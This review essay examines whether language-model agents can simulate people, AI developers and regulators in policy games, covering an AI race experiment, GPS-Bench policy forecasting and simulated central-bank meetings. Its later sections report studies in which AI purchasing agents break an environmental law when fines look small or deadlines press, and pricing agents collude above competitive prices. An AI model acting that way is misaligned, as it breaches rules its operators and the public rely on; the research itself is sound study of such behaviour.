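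People could respond to a fallback in different ways. One person might insist on a third of the 100 points and never take less than the fallback. Another might want the fallback plus a third of the remaining points. With no fallback, both refuse offers below 33, so no data from the original game can distinguish them. With a fallback of 40, the first refuses offers below 40. The second wants 40 plus a third of the remaining 60, and so refuses anything below 60, including an offer of 50. R1-Distill's behaviour under the new payoffs matches the first person's. If most people resemble the second, the model is wrong about people even though its arithmetic is correct.

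The human results may not show how AI developers would respond to incentives. They come mainly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel playing for modest stakes. A large AI developer has lawyers and accountants who can calculate an expected penalty, so it may follow incentives more closely than students do. It may also care about its reputation or about staying ahead of a competitor, which payoff tables don't include. An agent that always maximises its points could be a better model of some companies than of most people, but confirming this would require data on companies.

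SILICA provides little evidence about the most capable models. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill was the only model trained to reason, and it completed only part of the programme. Larger models did not consistently behave more like people. Larger Qwen3 models came much closer to human behaviour in the game with requests from 11 to 20, but the largest contributed nothing by the last round of the public goods game, when people still contribute something.

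BehaviorBench and the studies by Vivalt and by Shao and colleagues provide the closest evidence on newer models, but none of them altered the payoffs of a familiar game in this way. A frontier model would very probably recognize that 40 points is more than 37, but like the overly rational twins, it might pursue points more consistently than people do.

A better test would compare people's choices with both an agent's choices and a model's predictions. Researchers could recruit participants for the ultimatum game with a fallback of 40, have a current model play the responder, and separately ask the same model to predict the participants' choices before anyone has seen them. Offers of 45 and 50 would be the most informative, because a responder who cares only about points would accept both, while a person who wants a fair share of the remainder may refuse them.

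## Do agents behave like competing AI developers?

The ultimatum and public goods games test how agents respond to incentives in general. More specifically, an AI developer must choose between careful work and speed while watching its competitors and its regulator. Researchers have built two games for language models around this choice, one with a developer, a regulator and a user, and the other a race between developers. The race is the more informative test because people have played it too, so their choices can be compared with the models'.

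### A game of users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play three roles. The user decides whether to trust an AI system enough to adopt it, the developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them. The players don't communicate, and each prompt describes the payoffs.

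If the user adopts an AI system, the developer and the regulator each gain 4 points, the regulator because its budget supposedly grows with the industry. The user also gains 4 points if the system is safe. With an unsafe system, the user gains 0.8 points in one version of the game and loses 0.4 in another. The developer loses 0.5 points by complying with the rules, and the regulator loses either 0.5 or 5 by enforcing them. A developer that breaks the rules under a strict regulator loses 1.5 points. The regulator loses another 0.5 by punishing it but also earns a reward, whose size the researchers varied.

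Suppose users adopt AI regardless. Under a strict regulator, a developer gets 3.5 points for complying and 2.5 for breaking the rules. Under a lenient one, it gets 4 for breaking them. Compliance therefore depends on enforcement. But the regulator receives 4 points whether it is strict or lenient, so it has little reason to enforce the rules unless the reward for catching offenders is large enough.

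In a second version, which Buscemi and colleagues call conditional trust, the regulator's record is public and users adopt AI only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator now gets nothing. A strict regulator facing a compliant developer gets 3.5 points if enforcement is cheap and loses 1 point if it is expensive. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population, predicts that conditional trust leads to adoption and compliance when enforcement is cheap, and to neither when it is expensive.

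Buscemi and colleagues ran the game with GPT-4o in all three roles and again with Mistral Large. The table shows the usual outcome of a single round under conditional trust.

| Cost of enforcement | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Adoption and compliance | Adoption and compliance | Neither |
| High | Neither | Mostly adoption and compliance | Neither |

In the theory, the outcome depends on the cost of enforcement. But GPT-4o responded well to conditional trust at both costs and Mistral Large responded badly at both, so each model agreed with the theory in only one row.

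A government deciding whether to publish its AI regulator's inspection record would get opposite predictions from simulations with GPT-4o and Mistral. GPT-4o agents playing users mostly distrusted AI when they had no such information, which suggests that publication would build trust. Mistral agents tended to trust and comply without the information, even when enforcement was expensive, but stopped doing both when trust became conditional on it, which suggests that publication would destroy trust. There are no data on real users and developers in this game to show which prediction is right.

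GPT-4o also did not simply follow the payoffs. In the version where even unsafe AI gives users 0.8 points, a user without information about the regulator always gains by adopting, but GPT-4o's users mostly refused when enforcement was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the model mixed the payoffs with what it had learned about the public's real distrust of AI. If so, the simulated users carried a habit formed under present conditions into a game with different rules, as we would expect from the Lucas critique.

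Small changes to the set-up also affected the results. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, whereas Mistral's cooperated less at first and then recovered. Giving only one player a one-line personality, such as a preference for moving fast, often changed GPT-4o's usual outcome from trust to distrust.

Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a language model to choosing which group of people to recruit for an experiment. This comparison is generous because nobody knows which developers or users GPT-4o represents, whereas researchers can describe a group of people and argue about which population it represents.

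At a minimum, researchers can repeat a simulation with several models. Dave and colleagues ran their simulated market in AI benchmarks with three model families to check that the order of their main results did not depend on the choice of model. A separate limitation is that the prompts for the simulated developers contain no section on the regulator's interventions, so the developers learn of a measure only through its effects and cannot prepare for an announced rule.

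### The rules of the AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race between two companies. In every round, each player chooses between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves the company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earns more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a one in five chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average.

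The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, and companies that tie share the prize. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of this is

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe,

where the maximum risk is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group. A company that comes second faces no such risk and keeps its points from the individual rounds.

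In a nine-round race between a company that always plays unsafe and one that always plays safe, the unsafe company earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 points from the rounds and wins the 100-point prize, for a total of 121.6. Its risk of a setback equals the maximum because it played unsafe every time. With a maximum of 0.1, it can expect 0.9 × 121.6, or about 109 points. With a maximum of 0.9, it can expect only about 12. If both companies always play safe, they tie and receive 9 + 50 = 59 points each. The table gives the expected points for these and the other combinations.

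| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Maximum risk 0.1 | Maximum risk 0.6 | Maximum risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, both companies do far better if they both play safe than if they are both reckless, but playing safe is easy to exploit. A company that plays unsafe once and safe in the other eight rounds finishes half a step ahead of a rival that always plays safe. The first company's risk of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, so even when the maximum is 0.9, it can expect about 99 points.

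A company can also do better by coming second than by tying. If it starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival, it ends half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps 16.6 points. At a maximum risk of 0.9, its expected score from a tie is only 6.8 points. In a version of the researchers' theoretical model where successful strategies spread quickly, nearly all play is therefore unsafe at a maximum risk of 0.1 or 0.6, but almost none is at 0.9.

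### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment and 338 entered the main analysis. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, but about 56% of choices were unsafe at both levels. People's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played either.

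The researchers then added a group with a maximum risk of 0.1, which played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the new group played months later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The difference was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk. The best estimate is thus that people play unsafe about 8 percentage points less often when the maximum risk rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the true effect could be close to zero.

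The rival's previous move made a clearer difference. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose unsafe as after the rival chose safe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result fits other repeated games, in which people also tend to copy their opponents.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, has weaker support. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The opposite pattern appeared only when the analysis let the effect of position depend on each player's last move. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because unsafe play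 is what puts a company ahead.

If real developers copy their rivals in this way, a rule that lets each company see that the others are complying might achieve more than a heavier penalty. A simulation could show this only if its agents also reacted to their rivals.

### How language models played

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) compared these people with seven language models playing the same race, with 60 players per model. In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 nano was closest to people, at 54%. Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

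A law that made AI companies pay more of the cost of their own accidents would resemble raising the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues report results at each risk level for five of the models, which can be compared with the human figures. The human figures leave out the first round, so small differences mean little.

| Share of unsafe play | Maximum risk 0.1 | Maximum risk 0.6 | Maximum risk 0.9 | Change from 0.1 to 0.9 (points) |
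|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe almost as often as people did when the maximum risk was 0.9, but it responded about six times as strongly as they did to the change in risk.

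Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and in almost none at high risk, which is closer to the theoretical prediction than to how people played. GPT-5.4 nano matched people best, both in how often it played unsafe and in how much that changed with risk, but each model's figures in the table come from only 20 players in ten races, so luck may have played a part.

The models also covered a narrower range of strategies than people did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group players by how they played the first five rounds, without defining the groups in advance. It found eleven groups, and people appeared in all of them. All of the Opus 5 players and 93% of the Sonnet 5 players fell into two groups, and in both groups the two companies began by playing safe. Three mostly safe groups contained 95% of the GPT-5 nano players.

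Some of this narrowness comes from comparing 340 different people with one model that plays against copies of itself. A simulated industry could use a mixture of models instead. Researchers would have to choose the proportions, and could follow Manning and Horton by fitting the mixture to human play at one risk level and testing it at another.

Models with similar averages can also respond to different things. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped to predict a player's next move. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5 nano, whose moves depended more on its position in the race. These figures are correlations, and they are not very informative for a model that plays safe almost every time. Still, a researcher who used GPT-5 nano to test a rule that makes rivals' safety measures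 public would probably find that it has no effect, because the simulated companies hardly react to one another.

Personas had far more influence than any of this. Pham and colleagues tested some models with six personas, ranging from very cautious to very risk-loving. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. So a researcher who describes one simulated developer as bold and another as careful may largely determine the result by doing so.

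### Whether the models understood the race

A model can choose safe or unsafe in the correct format without following the race. Pham and colleagues checked this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules and every question about the payoff from a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

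A player that can't keep track of the two companies' positions can't respond sensibly to falling behind, however well it knows the rules. Its moves may instead follow the wording of the prompt. Pham and colleagues presented the race to Qwen as eight stories with the same rules. Qwen never played unsafe in the technology story, at any risk level, but did so up to about a third of the time in some of the others.

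The audit covered only this one model, which was not among the seven that the researchers compared with people. The larger models are very probably better at the arithmetic, and it would be hard for Opus 5 to respond so sharply to risk without some grasp of the payoffs. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before they could play, and 27 had to leave after failing it five times. Simulated developers should have to pass the same test, which would be an easy way to check that they understand the game.

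### From laboratory players to AI companies

Even an agent that played exactly like these people might be a poor model of an AI company. Winning the race was worth £2. Each person had two minutes to make a decision that a company might discuss for months with lawyers and investors. The players couldn't talk to each other, and there was no regulator. In the game, a setback hurt only the company that caused it, and only if that company was winning, whereas a real accident could harm the public and could also happen to a company in second place.

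Opus 5 could behave more like real developers than the participants did, since a company with a 90% chance of losing everything might react much more strongly than a person with £2 at stake.

Real developers also have options that the game leaves out. Players can't stop, because even safe development moves a company forward at a fixed speed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds with a mathematical model of two firms that can pause. In one pattern of behaviour, both firms always race at full speed. In the other, the firm that is behind races, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits until safety or its rival catches up.

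When the danger is low, joint pacing can't last. Over an intermediate range of danger, both racing and joint pacing are stable, meaning that neither company would gain by changing course alone. The same incentives can then lead the companies to race or the leader to pause, depending on what each company expects of the other. Even an agent that understands the incentives perfectly can't infer from them which pattern real companies would follow, so a simulation's result would depend heavily on how inclined the chosen model is to cooperate.

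Language models vary widely in how inclined they are to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in auctions and coordination games, but in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once.

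Researchers also can't use such a score to predict how a model will behave in the AI race. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model in Affonso's games, was the safest in the race. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time in Affonso's games but played unsafe 73% of the time in the first five rounds of the race. Safe play also protects a company from a setback, so it isn't purely cooperative. But self-protection doesn't explain why GPT-5 Nano stayed safe at a maximum risk of 0.1, when playing unsafe would have earned more.

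### When the regulated party is an AI agent

Companies have begun to let language models place orders, set prices and negotiate for them. If a rule applies to what such an agent does, a test of that rule can use the same model that the company uses. The model then doesn't need to behave like a person, because no person is making the decision.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each assistant had instructions to keep costs down and a note about an environmental law that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The study varied the wording of the law and the description of its enforcement. Overall, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

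Gemini 3 Flash always complied with a firmly worded law when the prompt mentioned no penalty. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Five of the other models always complied, both when no penalty was mentioned and when an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

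Gemini apparently treated the law as binding until the prompt specified a fine for breaking it, and then compared the fine with the savings. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect in people in 2000, when they found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine for doing so. An analyst who had only seen fines of different sizes, as in the audit example, would not expect introducing a fine to reduce compliance.

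Other details of the prompt had large effects too. With a neutrally worded law and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time if it had read that another company had been fined. Under the same conditions, compliance fell to 9% or less for every model when an employee had an urgent deadline. A regulator would therefore have to test the right model with the prompts and pressures that agents face at work.

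In simulated markets, too, it can be hard to tell which part of a rule the agents respond to. In *Institutional AI* (2026), language models run firms that may divide a market between them instead of competing. When the market's regulator penalises a firm, the firm receives a message with the size of the penalty and advice on how to recover, such as selling a wider range of goods. If the firm then changes its behaviour, it may be responding to the penalty or just following the advice.

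*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested warnings and incentives separately. Pricing agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 charged more than the competitive price, but by a smaller margin than the GPT-4 agents in an earlier study. A warning in the prompt brought prices only part of the way down to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor had the strongest effect.

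The Lucas critique still applies to the companies that use the agents, because they choose the model and its instructions, and a new rule can change both choices. Suppose a regulator tests the environmental law on the purchasing assistants in use today and finds 90% compliance. Once the law makes their purchases more expensive, some companies may switch to a model that complies less often or tell the assistant to put savings first. The test would then overestimate compliance, even though it measured the original assistants correctly. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, a board policy of minimising costs reduced compliance to almost nothing in five of the twelve models.

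Agents' behavior also changes unintentionally when developers replace their models. In Affonso's games, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The drop didn't extend to OpenAI's larger models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But a company that upgraded its cheap negotiating agent could have ended up with one that behaved quite differently under the same rules.

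In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied how new models would affect a regulator's choice of market rules. They used records of 13 models that had bargained, negotiated and tried to persuade one another under various rules. For each set of available models, they calculated which model each side would choose and which rules would then be fairest or most efficient. When they added another model, the regulator's earlier choice was no longer the best in 43% to 53% of cases, depending on the game and the regulator's aim.

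The new model can have this effect even if nobody uses it. In one example, the original rules had a perfect fairness score of 1.00. A new model then became available that one side would have used under those rules, which would have lowered the score to 0.976. The regulator did better by switching to rules that scored 0.990, under which neither side wanted to use the new model. The switch still moved money from one side to the other.

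Keeping the old rules in this example would have caused only a small loss, and a rule that is no longer the best may still be good enough. Shapira and colleagues also assume that both sides always pick the model that serves them best, which real companies may not do. But a regulator can't know how much a new release matters without repeating the test. With AI agents, the regulator can at least do this before companies start to use the new model, by running it under both the old rules and the proposed ones.

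## Do simulated institutions predict what real policies did?

The races and bargaining games involve no real laws, so their results can't be checked against what a law did. GPS-Bench, a benchmark from September 2026, makes some such checks possible. It collects 1,233 bills, laws, regulations and other documents on AI policy, mostly American, and includes 679 human-annotated cases. A model has to predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 types of actor it will affect, whether it will help or harm each of them, and how they will respond. Cases from before 2024 are used for training and later ones for testing.

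Official records show whether a bill became law, but human coders judge a law's effects from its text and published commentary. *gps bench ai bills* (2026), which describes an August version of the data, reports 398 commentaries, 165 of them by law firms. A high score on effects therefore means that a model agrees with informed readers of a law, who may be wrong about what it did.

The coders also have to make difficult judgements. Intel received grants under the Chips and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. But the benchmark lists Intel as harmed, because the government later turned the grants into a stake of about 10% in the company.

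### The 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. GPS-Bench simulates responses to this rule with ten language model agents. Each agent receives the rule and a dated record of one actor's earlier positions, resources and relationships. It then gives that actor's response and states whether the rule helps or harms the actor. The table shows some of the answers.

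| Actor | Position on the controls | Effect on the actor |
|---|---|---|
| US government and Congress | Expand them | Helped |
| US chipmakers | Loosen the limits | Harmed |
| Chinese government | Leave them in place | Helped |
| Chinese AI labs | Loosen the limits | Harmed |
| TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker | Loosen the limits | Helped |

The chipmakers' answer is easy to follow. They can sell less to China, so they lose revenue and lobby for looser limits. GPS-Bench notes that NVIDIA later wrote off $5.5 billion on its H20 chips. That loss followed a further restriction in 2025, so it supports the direction of the prediction but can't show how much the 2022 rule cost. The Chinese government's answer is more debatable. Its agent treats the controls as a reason to build up a domestic chip industry, which might benefit the country in ten years, but a single "helped" can't also express the immediate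 loss of access to chips.

The agents then spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another, but none of their 270 messages changed an actor's position. In a different format, where agents could offer each other deals, the agent playing the US government did change its position. On its own, it favored extending the controls to the A800 and H800, weaker chips that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. After the chipmakers offered it data and help with lobbying allies, it agreed to tiered limits instead. The real US government extended the controls to both chips in October 2023, so the agent's original position was closer to the actual policy than the one it negotiated. However, the agent may have recalled this policy rather than predicted it, since the language models in this case study were trained on text written as late as 2024.

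### One forecaster or many agents

Building a simulated society takes far more work than asking a language model what a policy will do. To test whether the extra work improves the forecast, GPS-Bench compares two ways of prompting the model. In the joint version, a single call lists all the affected actors and asks for a neutral analyst's view of the policy. In the independent version, the model receives a separate call for each actor and is told to be that actor and reason only from its own interests.

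The score is called macro-F1. For the answer "helped", precision is the share of the model's "helped" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the actors who were really helped that the model finds. They combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "helped" and "harmed". Suppose an AI law helps six companies and harms four, and a model predicts it will help all ten. Precision for "helped" is 0.6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.75. F1 for "harmed" is 0, so macro-F1 is only 0.375, although the model was right about 60% of the companies. On GPS-Bench, always giving the more common answer scores 0.39.

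| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One call that sees every actor | 0.77 |
| Independent agents | 0.65 |
| Agents that see the others' answers once and revise | 0.64 |
| Agents after three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

The main results come from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-V3 and a larger Qwen model also scored higher with a single call than with independent agents (0.71 versus 0.60 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.71 versus 0.64 for Qwen). All three models are old, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

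Agents that each simulate one actor don't compare how a policy affects different actors. A law that restricts online platforms may benefit consumers and give regulators more power, which is easier to see when a single call covers all of them. An agent that considers only itself also tends to overestimate its own involvement. A typical bill affected about 5 of the 34 types of actor, but far more of the independent agents answered that it affected them. GPT-3.5's F1 for identifying the affected actors was 0.39 with a single call and 0.25 with independent agents.

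Messages restore some of this context, but they don't reliably improve the score. In a longer test on 20 bills, Qwen's independent agents scored 0.735. The score fell to 0.65 after ten rounds in which agents tried to persuade partners they had chosen. They mostly approached partners who already agreed with them, so they had little chance to learn anything new. With adversarial debate, the score was 0.73.

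The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing context, because the single call also replaces role-play with an analyst's view. Asking a neutral analyst about one actor at a time would separate the two explanations. Either way, the result fits Anthis and colleagues' advice to ask a model for an expert's prediction.

Making the personas more detailed, by describing what each actor wants and fears, raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.61 to 0.45. When the prompt also contained 16 examples of how earlier bills had affected various actors, all three models scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

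### What the actors do

The models are much worse at predicting what actors will do than at predicting who gains or loses. GPS-Bench has 2,466 cases in which an actor either took some public action in response to a measure or verifiably took none. Models choose from 15 kinds of action, such as complying. Always predicting compliance gives an F1 of 0.12 across all actions, while DeepSeek scored 0.15 and Qwen 0.13. When the prompt included everything the actor had done about earlier bills, DeepSeek scored 0.18 and Qwen 0.25.

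Qwen also almost never predicted inaction. When the prompt listed the actor's past actions, Qwen correctly predicted only 1% of the cases in which the actor did nothing. A simulated AI industry built on this model would respond publicly to nearly every proposal, even though real companies ignore many of them.

Another test was more like a simulation. One model described what an actor would do, and a second model inferred from this description whether the actor gained or lost. Its answers were right 62% of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer, and macro-F1 was 0.44. Asking DeepSeek directly about the same cases gave a macro-F1 of 0.56. The two-step method was at a disadvantage because the second model judged the actor's response, and a company harmed by a law may respond in a way that helps it. But any simulation that derives a policy's effects from its agents' actions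 has to predict those actions and infer their effects correctly.

### Training on the record

GPS-Bench also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples from before 2024. Human coders labelled some of the examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled others based on documents it had retrieved. On a test set with only human labels, the model's macro-F1 for predicting whether a policy helped or harmed was 0.604 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 0.630 with Claude's labels alone, 0.673 with human labels alone and 0.716 with both.

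The team reports a higher score of 0.85 on a larger test set of 1,331 cases, which groups the actors into 12 broad roles. Claude produced some of the labels counted as correct in that set, so the fine-tuned model may have scored well partly by learning how Claude labels things. The 0.77 for a single call comes from another set, with 34 types of actor, and isn't comparable with either result.

Fine-tuning teaches a model how each kind of actor fared under past measures, but not the mechanisms behind those outcomes. It should therefore help more to predict the effects of another state's disclosure law than those of the first licensing scheme for advanced models.

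### Whether a bill will pass

GPS-Bench uses balanced accuracy to score predictions of whether a measure passed. This is the average of the share of adopted measures predicted correctly and the share of failed measures predicted correctly. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 0.5.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
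| The bill and the events that led up to it | 0.89 |
| The bill and a synthesis from many agents | 0.96 (contaminated) |

Jurisdiction predicts the outcome so well because the collection combines very different legal systems. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, only 14 became law. The August version of the data contains 44 Chinese documents, none of which failed, since China mostly issues AI rules as regulations, notices and standards instead of putting bills to a vote. A forecaster who knows only where a document comes from will usually be right. The language model did worse than such a forecaster when given only the bill, and only slightly better when also given the earlier events.

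The team treats the 0.96 as an upper bound because knowledge of the outcome may have leaked into the forecast. One possible source is the bill summaries, which for most American bills reveal the outcome even after the team removed phrases such as "signed into law". When models were given only the titles of 329 American bills, they scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Titles contain less information than summaries, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

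The other source is the model's recall of its training data. When the team asked several models about six outcomes from 2023 or later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. GPT-3.5 got four right, although its training data supposedly ended in September 2021.

Using only bills whose fate became known after the model's training ended would address this problem, but hardly any of those bills have failed. Adoption is known at once, whereas a bill usually counts as failed only when the legislature adjourns, which can take two years. For a model trained up to January 2025, the team found 87 later bills, of which only 19 had a known outcome and enough documentation. Eighteen of those had passed, and the other was a state bill that the governor vetoed. Two withdrawn international measures bring the number of failures to three. With so few failures, a single lucky guess changes balanced accuracy by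 about 17 percentage points, so the team left this test out of its main results.

### Making a model forget

Researchers often try to solve the memory problem by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and about 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. They told the models to use only what people knew before 2023. If the instruction worked, models would do equally well on questions that resolved before and after their training ended. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions, and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

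Later questions might be harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, they did about equally well.

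Reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the other models, yet later events almost never appeared in their written reasoning. So hindsight may affect a simulated regulator's decision even when its written reasoning shows no sign of it.

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this for each year from 2013 to 2024. Versions that could have read about later events predicted share returns better than versions that couldn't, which suggests that hindsight had been inflating such results. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, so they are probably too weak to play an AI company or a regulator convincingly.

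*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only a date and asked whether American economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. Models that could not have known the answer scored up to 0.64, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. They seem to have relied on associations with particular dates and eras. GPT-3.5's four correct outcomes out of six may therefore include some informed guesses. A simulated legislature should likewise have to beat a baseline, the 0.86 that a forecaster gets from the jurisdiction alone.

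Changing the circumstances of a known case is another way to make memory less useful. In an earlier version of GPS-Bench, a model correctly predicted 77% of 48 real decisions on AI policy. The team then reversed the decisive incentive in five cases, for example by moving a vetoed bill on advanced models to the week after a catastrophic AI attack. The model's prediction changed in the expected direction all five times, so it wasn't just repeating outcomes it knew. However, the expected direction was the team's judgement, since nobody has observed how a legislature would act after such an attack.

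### Coalitions that depend on an instruction

A society of agents can also produce a picture of who would work with whom, which a single forecast doesn't. In a larger version of the export control case, 13 agents proposed joint projects to one another over six rounds and formed 77 coalitions. None included both an American and a Chinese actor. The agents formed rival groups. One planned a chip factory in Arizona that excluded China, and the other set up a Chinese chip fund.

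GPS-Bench then required each agent to include a partner from the rival side. This time, 37 of 72 coalitions included both sides, and their deals included a class of less powerful chips that both sides would verify and trade freely. An official using the simulation to judge whether the controls left room for a deal with China could therefore find that none of the coalitions included both sides, or that about half did, depending on one line in the prompt. GPS-Bench attributes the contrast to the instruction and doesn't present it as an emergent finding.

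*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that simulation results are commonly sensitive to the rules of exchange. With the same agents and payoffs, changing those rules altered the results about as much as large differences between model families did. Rules affect real negotiations too, so this sensitivity isn't a fault in itself. But the simulation can't show which rules the real actors follow, so a researcher needs other evidence for that.

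The team compared one simulated coalition with what happened. In 2024 the United States began a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power. In the simulation, the agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on it, without seeing the other's proposal. In reality, NVIDIA committed $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they were two of six companies that made separate commitments to the government programme. The simulation identified plausible participants but produced a deal between two firms, missing the government's role in bringing them together. The case was absent from the fine-tuning data, but the underlying Qwen model's original training data may have included it.

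### Simulated central bankers and finance chiefs

Few institutions have made as many comparable decisions as the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated 218 of the committee's meetings between 2000 and June 2026. GPT-4o played the members, using their biographies and the economic data available at the time. Before each meeting, the researchers reset the simulation to the actual interest rate and the committee's latest statement.

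The simulated decisions missed the real ones by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A forecast of no change would have missed by 12.6. At the 74 meetings where the committee changed the rate, the simulation missed by 12.8 basis points on average, and a forecast of no change would have missed by 37.0.

Discussion didn't improve the forecasts here either. When Kazinnik and Sinclair used a mechanical voting model to combine the members' initial opinions, the average error was 7.5 basis points. Discussion mainly produced agreement, and dissent was about 40% higher without it.

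GPT-4o could state 97.2% of the real decisions from memory. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation didn't rely on this, because its error was similar for meetings before the model's training ended (8.2 basis points) and after (9.1). Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings whose outcomes GPT-4o could recall. This is good evidence against simple recall. But the 22 meetings after training ended were easy to predict. The rate fell from 5.375% to 3.625% in a handful of cuts, so forecasting no change at every meeting would have missed by only about 8 basis points on average. The simulation was no more accurate than that forecast on the meetings GPT-4o can't have read about.

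The simulation did worst when the real committee departed from its habits. In 2022 the real committee raised rates by 75 basis points at several meetings in a row, while the simulated one kept choosing about 50. An agent that has learned how a central bank usually behaves would make this mistake, and a simulated AI regulator might similarly underestimate how sharply a real one would react to a serious accident.

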